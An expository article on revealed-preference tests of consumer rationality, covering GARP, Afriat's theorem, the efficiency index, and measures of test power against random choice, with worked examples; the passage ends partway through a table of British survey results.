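# Revealed-Preference Tests: How Many Observations It Takes to Reject Rational Choice

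## How a revealed-preference test works

A revealed-preference test checks whether a record of purchases could have come from a consumer who always chose the best affordable option according to some fixed ranking. The analyst needs only the prices the consumer faced and the quantities bought. Much of the method's appeal is that the analyst doesn't have to guess a formula for the consumer's tastes.

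Failing a revealed-preference test is stronger evidence than passing one. If no ranking could have produced the purchases, the consumer does not fit the model, unless the record contains mistakes. If some ranking could have produced them, the consumer may still be irrational. Gauthier, Malhotra and Troccoli Moretti (2026), in *A Frequentist Approach to Revealed Preference Analysis*, give the example of a grocery shopper observed on ten occasions, each time at different prices, whose purchases contain no inconsistency. The shopper may be rational, or may be inconsistent in ways that ten trips happened not to reveal, much as a student who guesses on a ten-question multiple-choice exam will sometimes pass. The data look the same in both cases, so how much we can learn from a pass depends on how likely an irrational shopper was to fail.

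### Budgets, bundles and revealed preference

A bundle is a list of quantities, one for each good. A budget is a price vector p and an income I, and the consumer can afford any bundle x whose total cost p·x (price times quantity, summed over the goods) is at most I. A choice function is any rule that assigns to each budget the bundle the consumer would choose. A rational demand is a choice function that always picks the affordable bundle with the highest value of some utility function, which assigns a number to each bundle.

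The analyst observes a consumer's choice function only at the budgets the consumer faced. A utility function or choice function rationalises these observations if it reproduces every one exactly.

If a consumer buys bundle x at prices p when another bundle y would have cost no more, economists call x directly revealed preferred to y. If y would have cost strictly less, the revealed preference is strict, because the consumer could have bought y plus a little more of something, so a consumer who likes having more must rank x strictly above y. If one purchase reveals a preference for x over y, and another reveals a preference for y over z, then x is indirectly revealed preferred to z, even if the consumer never chose x when z was affordable.

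The Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference (GARP) requires that no cycle of revealed preferences contain a strict preference. It allows cycles made up entirely of exact ties, because a consumer may be indifferent between the bundles.

A consumer has an income of 10 to spend on two goods. At prices (1, 2), the consumer buys the bundle (2, 4), which costs 2 + 8 = 10. At prices (2, 1), the consumer buys (4, 2), which also costs 10. At the first prices, (4, 2) would have cost only 8, so the first purchase reveals a strict preference for (2, 4) over (4, 2). At the second prices, (2, 4) would also have cost 8, so the second purchase reveals the opposite strict preference. No ranking of the bundles is consistent with both preferences, so the two choices violate the generalized axiom of revealed preference (GARP).

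Suppose instead that the consumer buys (4, 3) at prices (1, 2) and (3, 4) at prices (2, 1). Each bundle costs 10 at the prices where the consumer bought it and 11 at the other prices. Neither bundle was affordable when the consumer bought the other, so neither is revealed preferred to the other, and the pair passes the test.

The two budget lines cross at (10/3, 10/3), and part of each line lies inside the other budget. A violation requires a choice on both of these stretches, or a choice on one of them and a choice exactly at the crossing. In *The Empirical Content of Revealed Preference in High Dimensions*, Crawford and Tian (2026) draw this diagram for a different pair of budgets and mark the two stretches. All combinations of choices are consistent with rational choice except those that fall on the two marked segments. In the example here, choosing on both stretches means buying less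 than 10/3 units of the cheaper good at each budget. If the consumer had bought (2, 4) at the first budget and (3, 4) at the second, the data would have passed, even though (2, 4) is one of the two choices in the violating pair.

### Afriat's theorem

A utility maximiser's choices satisfy GARP. Utility can never rise along a chain of revealed preferences, and it must fall at a strict link, so a cycle containing a strict link would make the starting bundle strictly better than itself. More surprisingly, the converse also holds. If the data satisfy GARP, some well-behaved utility function fits them.

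Paul Samuelson began the line of work in 1938, objecting that modern demand theory still showed "vestigial traces of the utility concept" and proposing to start from choices instead. Samuelson's condition, now called the weak axiom, compares purchases two at a time, and by 1950 Samuelson accepted that it is slightly weaker than utility theory. That year Hendrik Houthakker added the stronger condition needed, the strong axiom, which covers chains of purchases of any length. In 1967 Sydney Afriat turned to finite lists of purchases, the kind of data analysts have. Varian (1982), in *The Nonparametric Approach to Demand Analysis*, coined the name GARP and showed how to test data for consistency with utility maximisation without assuming any particular form for utility or demand. Echenique (2019), in *New developments in revealed preference theory*, describes Afriat's theorem as the culmination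 of the theory.

Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah (2024), in *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles*, give a compact version with a full proof. Write xₜ for the bundle bought at observation t and pₜ for the prices then. For any finite list of purchases, the following are equivalent:

1. Some preference ranking with no local satiation rationalises the data. (No local satiation means that arbitrarily close to every bundle there is a better one.)
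2. The data satisfy GARP.
3. There are numbers uₜ and strictly positive numbers λₜ, one of each per observation, such that uₛ ≤ uₜ + λₜ pₜ·(xₛ − xₜ) for every pair of observations s and t.
4. A continuous, concave and strictly increasing utility function rationalises the data.

Without the condition about satiation in the first statement, the theory would rule out no purchases, because a consumer who is indifferent between all bundles could buy any of them.

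The inequalities in the third statement are the Afriat inequalities. One can read uₜ as the utility of the bundle bought at observation t and λₜ as the value of an extra unit of income there. Given such numbers, the utility function is easy to write down:

U(x) = the smallest, over all observations t, of uₜ + λₜ pₜ·(x − xₜ).

If the consumer could have afforded a bundle y at observation t, then pₜ·(y − xₜ) is zero or negative, so U(y) is at most uₜ. The Afriat inequalities guarantee that U(xₜ) equals uₜ, so no affordable bundle gives higher utility than the one the consumer bought.

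The harder step is deriving the utilities and λs from GARP. Dziewulski and colleagues sort the purchases by the length of the longest chain of strict revealed preference that leads down to each. Working down from the top, they give each purchase a utility low enough, and a λ large enough, that the inequalities with everything above it hold. They use GARP only once, for purchases at the same level.

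In the example's violating pair, each bundle costs 2 less than the other at the prices where the other was chosen, so the inequalities are u₁ ≤ u₂ − 2λ₂ and u₂ ≤ u₁ − 2λ₁. Adding them gives 0 ≤ −2(λ₁ + λ₂), which is impossible when both λs are positive. In the passing pair, each bundle costs 1 more than the other at the prices where the other was chosen, and u₁ = u₂ = 0 with λ₁ = λ₂ = 1 satisfies the inequalities. The formula then gives U(a, b) = min(a + 2b, 2a + b) − 10, where a and b are the quantities of the two goods.

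That utility function is rather crude. At prices (1, 2), the bundle (4, 3) is a best choice under it, but so is every other bundle on the budget line with at least 10/3 units of the first good. A smoother function, −a^(−1.41) − b^(−1.41), also fits both purchases (up to rounding) and makes each of them the single best choice. Many utility functions fit the same short list of purchases, so finding one that fits does not show that it is the consumer's.

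Deb, Kitamura and colleagues (2017) note in *Revealed Price Preference* that any consumer who maximises utility without satiation satisfies GARP, yet purchases that satisfy GARP can always be explained by a utility function with much stronger properties, including continuity and concavity. A finite list of purchases can therefore never count as evidence against either property. A maximiser with oddly shaped preferences always passes the test, which is the correct result under this definition of rationality.

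Deb and colleagues also point out that an analyst who records only groceries treats the total grocery bill as income. This assumes that the shopper's ranking of grocery bundles doesn't depend on what else the shopper buys. A rational shopper may fail the test if that assumption is false.

### Running the test

One can test for rational choice by solving the Afriat inequalities as a linear programming problem, but the usual procedure checks GARP directly. Talla Nobibon, Smeulders and Spieksma describe this procedure in *A Note on Testing Axioms of Revealed Preference*.

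1. Build the direct relation. For every pair of observations i and j, record a 1 if pᵢ·xᵢ ≥ pᵢ·xⱼ, meaning that the consumer could have afforded bundle j when buying bundle i, and a 0 otherwise.
2. Take the transitive closure. Wherever a chain of 1s leads from i to j, put a 1 for the pair (i, j) as well. This adds the indirect preferences.
3. Look for a strict reversal, that is, a pair with a 1 from i to j in the closure and with pⱼ·xⱼ > pⱼ·xᵢ. The data satisfy GARP if and only if there is no such pair.

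With two goods, the second step is unnecessary. Dziewulski and colleagues cite proofs that any two-good data with a longer cycle also contain a reversal between two purchases, so Samuelson's weak axiom and GARP are equivalent. This does not hold with three goods. In the example below, a consumer with income 10 makes three purchases. The table gives the cost of each bundle at each set of prices.

| Prices | (2, 1, 2) | (2, 2, 1) | (1, 2, 2) |
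|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2, 3) | 10, bought | 9 | 11 |
| (3, 1, 2) | 11 | 10, bought | 9 |
| (2, 3, 1) | 9 | 11 | 10, bought |

Checking the purchases in pairs finds no violation, because in each pair only one of the bundles was affordable when the consumer bought the other. But the first purchase reveals a preference for (2, 1, 2) over (2, 2, 1), and the second a preference for (2, 2, 1) over (1, 2, 2), so the closure ranks (2, 1, 2) above (1, 2, 2). At the third prices the consumer paid 10 for (1, 2, 2) when (2, 1, 2) cost 9, which reveals a strict preference in the opposite direction.

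The textbook method for computing the closure takes a number of operations that grows with the cube of the number of observations. Talla Nobibon and colleagues reduce this to the square by finding groups of purchases connected by a cycle, then checking whether any revealed preference within a group is strict. Both methods are quick for the numbers of purchases that usually come up, so the main limit is the number of observations available.

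### Size and power

Statisticians judge a test by two probabilities. Its size is the largest probability that it rejects a consumer who satisfies the model. Its power is the probability that it rejects a given consumer who violates it.

A choice function returns the same bundle every time the consumer faces the same budget, so the randomness in the test comes from sampling budgets. In Gauthier and colleagues' setup, the analyst draws n budgets independently from a distribution μ and records what the consumer chooses from each. Size and power are probabilities over this draw. Size is the worst-case probability of rejecting a rational consumer. Power is the probability of rejecting a particular irrational consumer, so it varies between irrational consumers even when n and μ are fixed.

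The GARP test has size zero because a rational consumer satisfies GARP at every list of budgets, so the test never rejects one. Statistical tests usually allow some chance of a false rejection, such as 5 percent, in exchange for more power.

But the result depends on exact records, preferences that don't change between purchases, and divisible goods. Dziewulski and colleagues give an example where divisibility fails. A consumer can buy only whole units, cares only about the total number of items, and has 3 to spend. At prices (3, 2), the consumer can afford one item of either kind, is indifferent between them, and buys the more expensive one. At prices (2, 3), the consumer again buys the more expensive item, which is now the other good. Both choices maximise utility, but together they violate GARP. John Quah and Matthew Polisson showed in 2013 that this problem disappears if the consumer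 also wants some divisible good, even one the analyst doesn't observe, because the consumer would then buy the cheaper item and spend the difference on the divisible good.

A size of zero is no evidence of power, since a test that passes everybody also has size zero. The GARP test has as much power as a size-zero test can have. It rejects every list of purchases that no utility function fits, and a test that rejected any other list would reject data that a rational consumer could have produced. Its power may still be tiny, though. With a single purchase it is zero against every consumer, because some utility function fits any single purchase.

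Suppose a consumer with an income of 10 always spends 80 percent of it on whichever good has the higher price. This consumer buys (2, 4) at prices (1, 2) and (4, 2) at prices (2, 1). These choices are the violating pair from the two-budget example, so the consumer is not rational. If an analyst draws ten budgets, each equally likely to be either of these two, the test rejects as soon as both have come up. The chance of that, which is the test's power, is 1 − 2 × 0.5¹⁰, or about 99.8 percent. If the second budget comes up only one time in twenty, as it might if the second good is nearly always the more expensive one in shops, the power falls to about 40 percent. It would then take 59 purchases to raise the power to 95 percent.

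The consumer, the test and its size are the same in both cases, and only the sampling distribution differs. The calculation was easy because I specified the consumer's full rule, which a real analyst does not know. Gauthier and colleagues avoid needing the rule by assuming that choices change gradually as budgets change, which rules out the sudden jump this consumer makes when the two prices cross.

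### The efficiency index

The GARP test gives only a pass or a fail, so a consumer who misses by a penny gets the same result as one who misses by half their income. Afriat proposed a measure of how bad the failure is, which Varian explains and applies in *Goodness-of-Fit for Revealed Preference Tests* (1990). For a fraction e between 0 and 1, xₜ counts as directly revealed preferred to y only if y would have cost at most e times what the consumer spent at observation t. At e = 1 this is the ordinary relation. As e falls, fewer comparisons count, and at e = 0 all data pass. The critical cost efficiency index (CCEI) is the largest e at which the data have no GARP violations.

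For the violating pair, scaling by e turns each budget of 10 into 10e, while the rival bundle costs 8. As long as 10e is more than 8, both strict preferences remain, and so does the violation. At e = 0.8 both comparisons become ties, and GARP allows a cycle of ties, so the index is 0.8. Varian interprets 1 − e as the share of income that the consumer may waste at each observation, which is up to a fifth for this consumer. The three-good consumer, whose rival bundles cost 9 out of 10, has an index of 0.9.

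*Revealed Rationality* (2026) points out that the index can equal 1 even when the data violate GARP. Suppose a consumer buys (10/3, 10/3) at prices (1, 2) and (4, 2) at prices (2, 1), spending 10 each time. At the first prices, (4, 2) would have cost only 8, so the first purchase reveals a strict preference for (10/3, 10/3). At the second prices, (10/3, 10/3) would also have cost 10, so the second purchase reveals a weak preference for (4, 2). These preferences form a cycle with one strict link, which violates GARP. Any e below 1 breaks the tie and removes the violation, so the index is 1. Such exact ties are rare in practice, but an analyst who reports only the index can miss them.

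Varian tried the index, along with two finer measures, on an experiment that Raymond Battalio and colleagues had published in 1973. The subjects were 38 long-term patients at the Central Islip State Hospital who worked for tokens and spent them on goods such as cigarettes, candy and milk. Over seven weeks the experimenters doubled some prices and halved others. Twenty-nine patients satisfied GARP. The other nine had efficiency indices of at least 0.91, except one at 0.81. Varian took this as evidence for the standard model of the consumer.

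Each patient faced only seven budgets, and the scores alone don't show how a patient who was maximising nothing would have done on the same seven. To find out, one has to choose a specific non-rational behaviour as the alternative and work out how often it would pass the test or score just as well. The oldest such alternative, from Gary Becker in 1962, is a consumer who picks a point on the budget line at random.

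## Power against random choice

Power can differ sharply even between consumers who follow nearly the same rule. Take a shopper with an income of 10 who always spends 60 percent of it on whichever good has the higher price. This shopper buys (4, 3) at prices (1, 2) and (3, 4) at prices (2, 1), the two purchases that passed the test earlier. No utility function could produce the rule, because the same shopper violates GARP at the closer prices (1, 1.1) and (1.1, 1). An analyst who sees only the first two budgets will never reject rational choice for this shopper, however many purchases the data contain. The earlier shopper, who follows the same rule but spends 80 percent, fails the test once the data include both budgets.

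### Choosing an alternative

Consumers can fail to maximise utility in many unrelated ways, and the theory doesn't single out one of them as the alternative against which to measure a test's power. In many textbook tests, by contrast, the null hypothesis more or less suggests the alternative. If a coin isn't fair, for example, it lands heads with some other probability, and one can plot power against that probability.

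Sometimes the research question determines the alternative. In *Consumer Demand Analysis According to GARP* (1992), Alston and Chalfant tested Australian purchases of beef, lamb, pork and chicken between 1970 and 1988, and the data passed. They worried that the test might have missed a change in tastes, so the relevant alternative was a consumer who maximises one utility function early on and a different one later.

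They adapt an example to show how easily such a change could go undetected. A consumer with 10,000 to spend puts a tenth of it into the first good when the prices are 99 and 101. Later, when both prices are 100, the consumer puts nine tenths into the first good. Despite this large change in tastes, the two purchases only narrowly violate GARP. Each bundle would have cost about 0.8 percent less than the budget at the prices where the consumer chose the other. If the consumer had bought 90.81 units of the first good in the later period instead of 90, there would have been no violation.

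Most analysts have no such specific suspicion. Hjertstrand (2019), in *Power Against Random Expenditure Allocation for Revealed Preference Tests*, recalls Varian's 2006 remark that few alternatives other than uniformly random choice can be applied to the same kind of data as the test itself. That is probably the main reason random choice became the standard.

### Uniform draws on the budget line

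Becker's random consumer is equally likely to choose any point on the budget line, so with two goods, half of the income goes to each on average. A rational consumer could split income equally at every budget, so a large group of random consumers buys less of a good when its price rises, just as rational consumers would. Becker argued in 1962 that a downward-sloping market demand curve is therefore no evidence that individuals maximise anything. GARP, however, applies to the individual choices, which are scattered along the whole line.

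Bronars (1987), in *The Power of Nonparametric Tests of Preference Maximization*, used this consumer to measure power. The analyst keeps the budgets that the real consumer faced, draws a random bundle on each, and checks the result for GARP violations. The analyst repeats this thousands of times, and the fraction of simulated consumers who violate GARP is the test's power against random choice. According to the workshop slides *A Three Stage Experimental Test of Revealed Preference* (2010), Bronars wanted to know whether GARP had any power when economists applied it to aggregate data like Varian's.

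In the two-budget example, a violation requires spending less than a third of income on the cheaper good at both budgets. A consumer who chooses uniformly at random does this with probability 1/3 at each budget, so the test rejects 1/9 of random consumers, or about 11 percent. With ten purchases, each equally likely to come from either budget, the test rejects when at least one purchase at each budget falls in that range, which happens about 69 percent of the time. The shopper who spends 80 percent of income on the more expensive good is rejected 99.8 percent of the time with ten purchases.

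With two goods and two observed purchases, a random consumer fails the test with probability below 1/4. Consider the bundle where the two budget lines cross. Let s be the cost of its first good as a share of income at the budget where that good is relatively cheap, and let s′ be the larger share at the other budget. A violation requires the consumer to spend a share below s on the first good at the first budget and above s′ at the second, so its probability is s(1 − s′). Since s′ is larger than s, this is less than s(1 − s), which is at most 1/4.

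A random consumer's chance of violating GARP approaches 1/4 when the two budgets are almost identical and their lines cross near the middle. The budgets in the taste-change example are like this, so the chance there is almost a quarter, but no choice on those budgets can waste more than about 1 percent of income. A rejection rate alone is therefore weak evidence of whether a design can reveal serious mistakes, and it makes sense to compute the efficiency index of the simulated consumers as well.

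Andreoni, Gillen and Harbaugh's *The Power of Revealed Preference Tests* (2013) applied Bronars's approach to two experiments. In one, subjects divided tokens between money for themselves and money for a partner at varying rates of exchange. In the other, they traded the size of a prize against the probability of winning it. Bronars had also proposed two milder kinds of randomness. The first gives each good an equal share on average, but the draws are less spread out. The second centres the draws on the average shares that people actually chose. The table gives the percentage of simulated and real consumers who violated GARP.

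| Consumers | Sharing with a partner | Prize against probability |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform draws on the budget line | 75 | 91 |
| Less dispersed draws, equal shares on average | 59 | 80 |
| Draws centred on actual average shares | 44 | 86 |
| The real subjects | 9 | 44 |

In the sharing experiment, the test's power is 75 percent or 44 percent, depending on how random choice is modeled. The subjects' choices were more consistent with rational choice than those of all three random consumers, which is some evidence that the subjects were not choosing at random.

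The uniform consumer has no tastes or habits, and hardly anyone worries that real shoppers are like that. If the budget lines cross far from the bundles that people tend to buy, a real but irrational shopper will probably pass the test. Bronars's power figure can still be high in that case, because the simulated consumers choose bundles that real ones never do. The uniform consumer also jumps between opposite ends of nearly identical budget lines. Gauthier and colleagues assume that choices change gradually, which would rule out such jumps.

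### Drawing from choices that people made

Andreoni and colleagues prefer alternatives that use the observed choices. In the simplest, the analyst gives each simulated consumer, at each budget, a bundle drawn at random from those that all subjects chose there.

Suppose two people face the two budgets from the example. One buys (2, 4) at the first and (3, 4) at the second, and the other buys (4, 3) and (4, 2). Both pass GARP. A simulated consumer gets (2, 4) together with (4, 2) a quarter of the time, and that pair violates GARP, so the power is 25 percent. If both people had bought (4, 3) and (3, 4), every simulated consumer would pass and the power would be zero. Uniform draws depend only on the budgets, so they give 11 percent in both cases.

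In the sharing experiment, 77 percent of the simulated consumers built from pooled choices violated GARP. This rate may overstate how demanding the test is, because pooling, like uniform draws, treats a person's choices at different budgets as unrelated, a flaw Aizcorbe pointed out in 1991. Some subjects kept everything and others split the money evenly, and each habit is consistent with GARP. A simulated consumer can mix the two, keeping everything at one budget and splitting evenly at the next, and it's not clear that anyone behaves that way.

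To fix this, Andreoni and colleagues draw simulated choices mostly from subjects who chose similarly at the other budgets. The analyst decides how similar those subjects must be. In the sharing experiment, 36 percent of simulated consumers fail the test at one moderate setting, and 15 percent fail at a stricter one. In the limit, where each subject is compared only with subjects who chose identically, the power is close to the 9 percent failure rate among real subjects. No setting is correct, so they suggest reporting the whole range.

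Another approach adds noise to each subject's own choices, to represent a person who has stable tastes but acts on them imprecisely. In the sharing experiment, 22 percent of the simulated consumers fail when the noise has a standard deviation of 5 tokens, and 38 percent fail when it is 25 tokens. With enough noise, the choices become uniform draws again. Noise of a few tokens is realistic, since more than 85 percent of the choices were in multiples of ten.

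In the prize experiment, adding a very small amount of noise to subjects' choices reduced the failure rate from 44 to 36 percent. Some subjects had violated GARP only through an exact tie, with an efficiency index of 1, and the noise moved their choices off the point where the budget lines crossed.

### How near the choices came to a violation

Another measure of power is how much the budgets would have to grow before a consumer who passed would fail. Andreoni and colleagues call this the Afriat Power Index because it reverses the efficiency index. For g ≥ 1, xₜ counts as revealed preferred to y if y would have cost at most g times what the consumer spent at observation t. The index is the smallest g at which violations appear. A value near 1 means that the consumer's choices lay close to where the budget lines cross, so a small change could have produced a failure.

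For the pair (4, 3) and (3, 4), each bundle costs 11 at the other prices and the income is 10, so the index is 1.1. Andreoni and colleagues suggest that an analyst who would tolerate an efficiency index of 0.95 should consider a test sufficiently powerful if this index is at most 1.05. By that standard, passing with this pair is weak evidence of rational choice. In the sharing experiment, 83 percent of subjects who passed had an index of at most 1.05, and 71 percent had an index of exactly 1.

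I would be careful with those numbers, because the index is not a probability and doesn't correspond to any particular irrational consumer. If two budget lines meet only at the corner where the subject keeps everything, a subject who chooses that corner both times gets a perfect index of 1. But violating GARP there would require choosing exactly the corner on the larger budget and something else on the smaller one, which a uniform draw does with probability zero. The index also depends only on the choices that come closest to a violation, so one pair of budgets that crosses near the choices is enough for a good score, even if all the others are uninformative.

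### Randomising part of the spending

Hjertstrand simulates a consumer who allocates only a fraction λ of spending at random. If w is the share of income that the real consumer spent on a good, and u is a share drawn uniformly, the simulated consumer spends the share (1 − λ)w + λu. Setting λ = 1 gives Bronars's uniform consumer, and setting λ = 0 reproduces the observed data. Repeating the simulation for values of λ in between gives a power curve for each person.

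The shopper who bought (4, 3) and (3, 4) spent 40 percent on the cheaper good both times, and a violation requires spending less than a third on it at both budgets. If λ, the random share of spending, is at most 1/6, no random draw can push the share on the cheaper good below a third, so the power is zero. Above 1/6, the power is (0.4 − 1/(15λ))², which is 1.8 percent when a quarter of the spending is random, 7.1 percent when half is, and 11.1 percent when all of it is. Somebody who spends 90 percent on the cheaper good could randomise more than 60 percent of their income at these budgets with no chance of failing the test.

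The simulated consumer here is mostly consistent and partly erratic, which seems much more plausible than one who is erratic about everything. But the random part pulls every simulated consumer towards equal spending on all goods, so Hjertstrand also gives a version in which the random shares average out to the observed ones. In that version, a good the consumer never bought always gets a share of zero. A subject who kept everything at every budget therefore keeps everything in every simulation too, and can never fail the test.

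Hjertstrand applied both versions to the sharing experiment and to a later experiment on giving, and found that for many subjects the power changes a good deal with λ. Readers have to judge which values of λ are reasonable, much as they have to judge what level of the efficiency index is acceptable.

All of these simulations start from what the consumer bought. If someone follows an irrational rule that happens to keep them far from the crossing points, as the 60 percent shopper does, the simulations will test for mistakes near the rule and won't show that the rule itself is a mistake.

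### Subtracting what random consumers would pass

In 1991 Reinhard Selten proposed scoring a theory by how often it is right minus the share of possible outcomes it allows. A theory that allows everything is always right, so it scores zero. Beatty and Crawford applied this idea to revealed preference in 2011, measuring predictive success as the fraction of real consumers who pass the test minus the fraction who would pass if they chose uniformly at random.

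In the two-budget example, 8/9 of all possible behaviour passes. Predictive success, the pass rate minus this share, is therefore at most 1 − 8/9 = 1/9, when every real consumer passes. If 80 percent pass, the score is about −0.09, because random consumers would pass more often.

In the sharing experiment, 91 percent of subjects passed, compared with 25 percent of uniform consumers, so the score is 0.66. In the prize experiment, 56 percent of subjects and 9 percent of uniform consumers passed, so the score is 0.47. The prize experiment was the more powerful test, as Bronars's measure indicated, but utility maximisation describes behaviour better in the sharing experiment.

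Predictive success has the same weaknesses as uniform draws, because they are used to measure the share of behaviour that passes. If everybody's choices cluster in a region where no violation is possible, the theory still gets full credit for their passing, although they could not have failed. Predictive success is also a score for a group. A single consumer at the two budgets can only score 1/9 for passing or −8/9 for failing, which adds nothing to the pass/fail result.

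### Making random choice the null hypothesis

All the methods so far treat the consumer as rational until proven otherwise, and then attach a warning about how weak the proof was. Cherchye, Demuynck and colleagues (2021), in *Are consumers rational?*, put the burden of proof on rationality instead. Their null hypothesis is that the consumer chooses at random, and the consumer counts as approximately rational only if the data are good enough to reject that. The paper appeared in a journal in 2025 as *Are Consumers (Approximately) Rational?*

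A bundle's ray is the fraction of its total quantity that each good makes up, so (2, 4) has the ray (1/3, 2/3). The random consumer draws a ray from a fixed distribution that does not depend on the budget, then buys as much as income allows in those proportions. The distribution can be anything, which avoids the arbitrary choice of uniform draws. A household fits this model if Ann always buys two units of cereal to one of milk, Bob always buys the reverse, and a coin toss decides who shops.

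If the consumer is random in this sense, then any ray could just as well have turned up at any other budget. The test uses this directly:

1. Compute the efficiency index of the actual purchases.
2. Shuffle the rays among the budgets, keeping the budgets fixed, and compute the index again. Do this for every possible shuffle, or for a large random sample of them.
3. Reject random choice at the 5 percent level if at most 5 percent of the shuffles score as high as the actual data.

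Under the null hypothesis of random choice, the actual data are one shuffle among many, so the chance that their index lands in the top 5 percent is at most 5 percent for any number of purchases. In one example with nine purchases and an index of 0.984, 2.49 percent of the 362,880 shuffles scored at least as high, so the test rejects random choice at the 5 percent level but not at the 1 percent level.

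For the pair (4, 3) and (3, 4), the index is 1, and swapping the rays lowers it to about 0.91. With only two arrangements, though, the smallest possible p-value is 1/2. Three purchases have only six arrangements, so a rejection at the 5 percent level requires at least four purchases.

This test swaps the usual null and alternative hypotheses, so its size is the chance of calling a random consumer approximately rational, and its power is the chance of identifying a consumer who is close to maximising. Cherchye and colleagues estimated this power by simulating consumers who waste at most 1 percent of their budget. The table shows how often the test identified them at the 5 percent level.

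| Purchases | 2 goods | 4 goods | 16 goods |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2% | 6% | 53% |
| 8 | 22% | 61% | 98% |
| 10 | 63% | 96% | 100% |
| 14 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

They also proved that the power goes to 1 as the number of purchases grows, provided that prices and incomes vary enough. A 2020 draft, also titled *Are consumers rational?*, shows that the chance of missing an approximately rational consumer after T purchases is at most (4/α)π^(T/4), where α is the significance level and π, which is at least 1/2, depends on how often small sets of purchases still look rational after a shuffle. Even with π at its minimum, at the 5 percent level the bound guarantees nothing with fewer than 26 purchases, and it takes 43 to guarantee a power of 95 percent. The simulations reached full power with 14, so the bound is very loose.

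On real data, the test rejected random choice much more often in an experiment than in household purchases. In the experiment, 76 subjects each made 50 choices between keeping money and passing it to another person. The test rejected random choice for 82 percent of them at the 5 percent level. Cherchye and colleagues then looked at the food purchases of 494 American households over two years, grouped into 26 periods of four weeks. About 84 percent of the households violated GARP, but their average efficiency index was 0.95, which usually counts as near-rational. The test rejected random choice for only 30 percent of them. For the other households, shuffled purchases scored about as well as real ones often enough that the test could not rule out chance.

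One possible reason is that approximate utility maximisation is consistent with so many patterns of choice. Cherchye and colleagues also tested a stricter model, in which utility is the value of the goods plus leftover money. The median efficiency index fell to 0.84, but the test gave better evidence against random choice, rejecting it for 39 percent of households.

This test can fail to reject random choice for consumers who do not choose randomly. The shopper who spends 80 percent on the more expensive good is entirely predictable, but at the two example budgets every shuffle scores at least as well as the real purchases, so the test never rejects random choice however many purchases there are. It also never rejects random choice for a perfectly rational consumer who always wants two units of cereal with one of milk, because all of that consumer's purchases lie on the same ray and shuffling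 the rays changes nothing. Cherchye and colleagues exclude the cereal-and-milk consumer from their definition of a maximiser by requiring that more of any single good always be better.

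## How the sampled budgets limit what can be detected

If income at the second budget in the two-budget example rises from 10 to 20 while prices stay at (2, 1), the consumer can afford everything in the first budget and more. Any bundle that uses up the 20 costs more than 10 at the first prices, except (10, 0), which costs exactly 10. A consumer who chooses uniformly at random picks that bundle with probability zero, so the first purchase reveals no preference over the second, and the test's power against random choice falls from 1/9 to zero. The shopper who spends 80 percent on the more expensive good also passes now, because the second bundle, (8, 4), would have cost 16 at the first prices.

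Two budgets cross when each contains bundles that the other does not. If one budget contains the other, only the choice from the larger budget can be revealed preferred to the choice from the smaller (exact ties aside). If every pair of budgets in the data is nested in this way, every revealed preference goes from a larger budget to a smaller one, so no chain of them can return to its start. A violation therefore requires at least one pair of budgets that cross.

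Two budgets cross when income rises proportionally more than one price and less than another. In the example the first price doubles and the second halves, so the budgets cross if the second income I lies between 5 and 20. In that range the power against random choice is (I − 5)(20 − I)/(45I). It peaks at 11.1 percent when I is 10 and falls to 7.4 percent at 15 and 3.2 percent at 18.

### Why household data rarely contain violations

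If a household spends 5 percent more this year than last, and no price has risen by more than 4 percent, this year's budget contains last year's. The two purchases then cannot violate GARP, whatever the household bought. National data on average spending follow this pattern in most years, because spending grows and prices mostly rise together. Varian encountered this problem in 1982.

Data on single households have a similar weakness if a household's total spending varies a lot while relative prices hardly change. Echenique, Lee and Shum, in *The Money Pump as a Measure of Revealed Preference Violations* (2011), used supermarket purchases partly because prices there change more often relative to spending than in the usual consumption surveys.

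An analyst could remove income growth by scaling every year's spending to the same real value. But the test result would depend on the price index, and a consumer who passes the test at those incomes might fail it at others.

### Placing budgets where violations would show

Blundell, Browning and Crawford, in *Nonparametric Engel Curves and Revealed Preference* (2001, published in *Econometrica* in 2003), found a way to choose the incomes used in the test. They assume that all households in the same year face the same prices, so comparing richer and poorer households in that year shows how demand changes with total spending at fixed prices, a relation called an Engel curve. With an estimated curve for each good and year, an analyst can predict what the average household would buy at any level of total spending, not just the actual average.

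1. Pick a level of total spending in the first year and read the bundle off the curves.
2. Set total spending in the second year to exactly what the first bundle costs at the second year's prices, and read off the new bundle.
3. Continue in this way through all the years. Each bundle is revealed preferred to the one before it, with nothing to spare.
4. Check whether any earlier bundle is strictly revealed preferred to a later one. If so, the data violate GARP.

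A sequential maximum power path sets each new income to the cost of the previous bundle at the new prices. Take the shopper who spends 80 percent on the more expensive good. At prices (1, 2) and income 10, this shopper buys (2, 4). That bundle would cost 8 at prices (2, 1), so the second income is set to 8 instead of 20. The shopper then buys (3.2, 1.6), which would have cost only 6.4 at the first prices. This is a violation, and it would not have appeared at an income of 20.

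The path is the best choice because it produces a violation whenever any other sequence of incomes with the same order of years and the same first bundle does. For the other sequence to produce a violation, spending each year must have been high enough to afford the previous year's bundle, so it was at least as high as on the path. Blundell and colleagues assume that nobody buys less of any good when total spending rises, so the path's bundles contain no more of any good than the other sequence's. If the other sequence's last bundle would have cost less at first-year prices than the consumer spent that year, the path's last bundle would have too, and the path also produces a violation.

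This guarantee holds for only one ordering of the years and one starting level of spending. Another ordering or starting level might still reveal a violation, so Blundell and colleagues keep the calendar order and try seven starting levels.

They also simulated the test's power along the path. With two goods and two periods, they put the chance of rejecting a random consumer at one half, which is the limit as the two periods' relative prices converge. At the prices in the two-budget example, the chance along the path is (4/9) ln 4 − 1/3, or about 28 percent, compared with 11 percent when both incomes are 10. With actual British prices for 22 goods over 20 years, the test rejected all 10,000 simulated random consumers.

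The test was also sensitive to noise. Blundell and colleagues took a consumer with constant budget shares, who satisfies GARP, and added random variation to those shares. When this noise equaled 0.5 percent of the variance in actual budget shares, the test rejected GARP 61 percent of the time. At 2 percent, it rejected GARP 97 percent of the time.

The test did badly at detecting slow adjustment. In that simulation, each year's purchases are a weighted average of last year's purchases and the best bundle for current prices. When the simulation started from median spending, the test rejected only if the weight on the best bundle was below 0.26, so a household that moved just 30 percent of the way to its optimum each year would pass.

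The real data came from the British Family Expenditure Survey for 1974 to 1993, with 75,753 two-adult households. The table gives the number of violations along each path, first in the raw estimates and then after allowing for sampling error in the curves.

| Total spending in 1974 | Violations in raw estimates | Significant at 10% | Significant at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st percentile | 1 | 0 | 0 |
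| 10th percentile | 1 | 0 | 0 |
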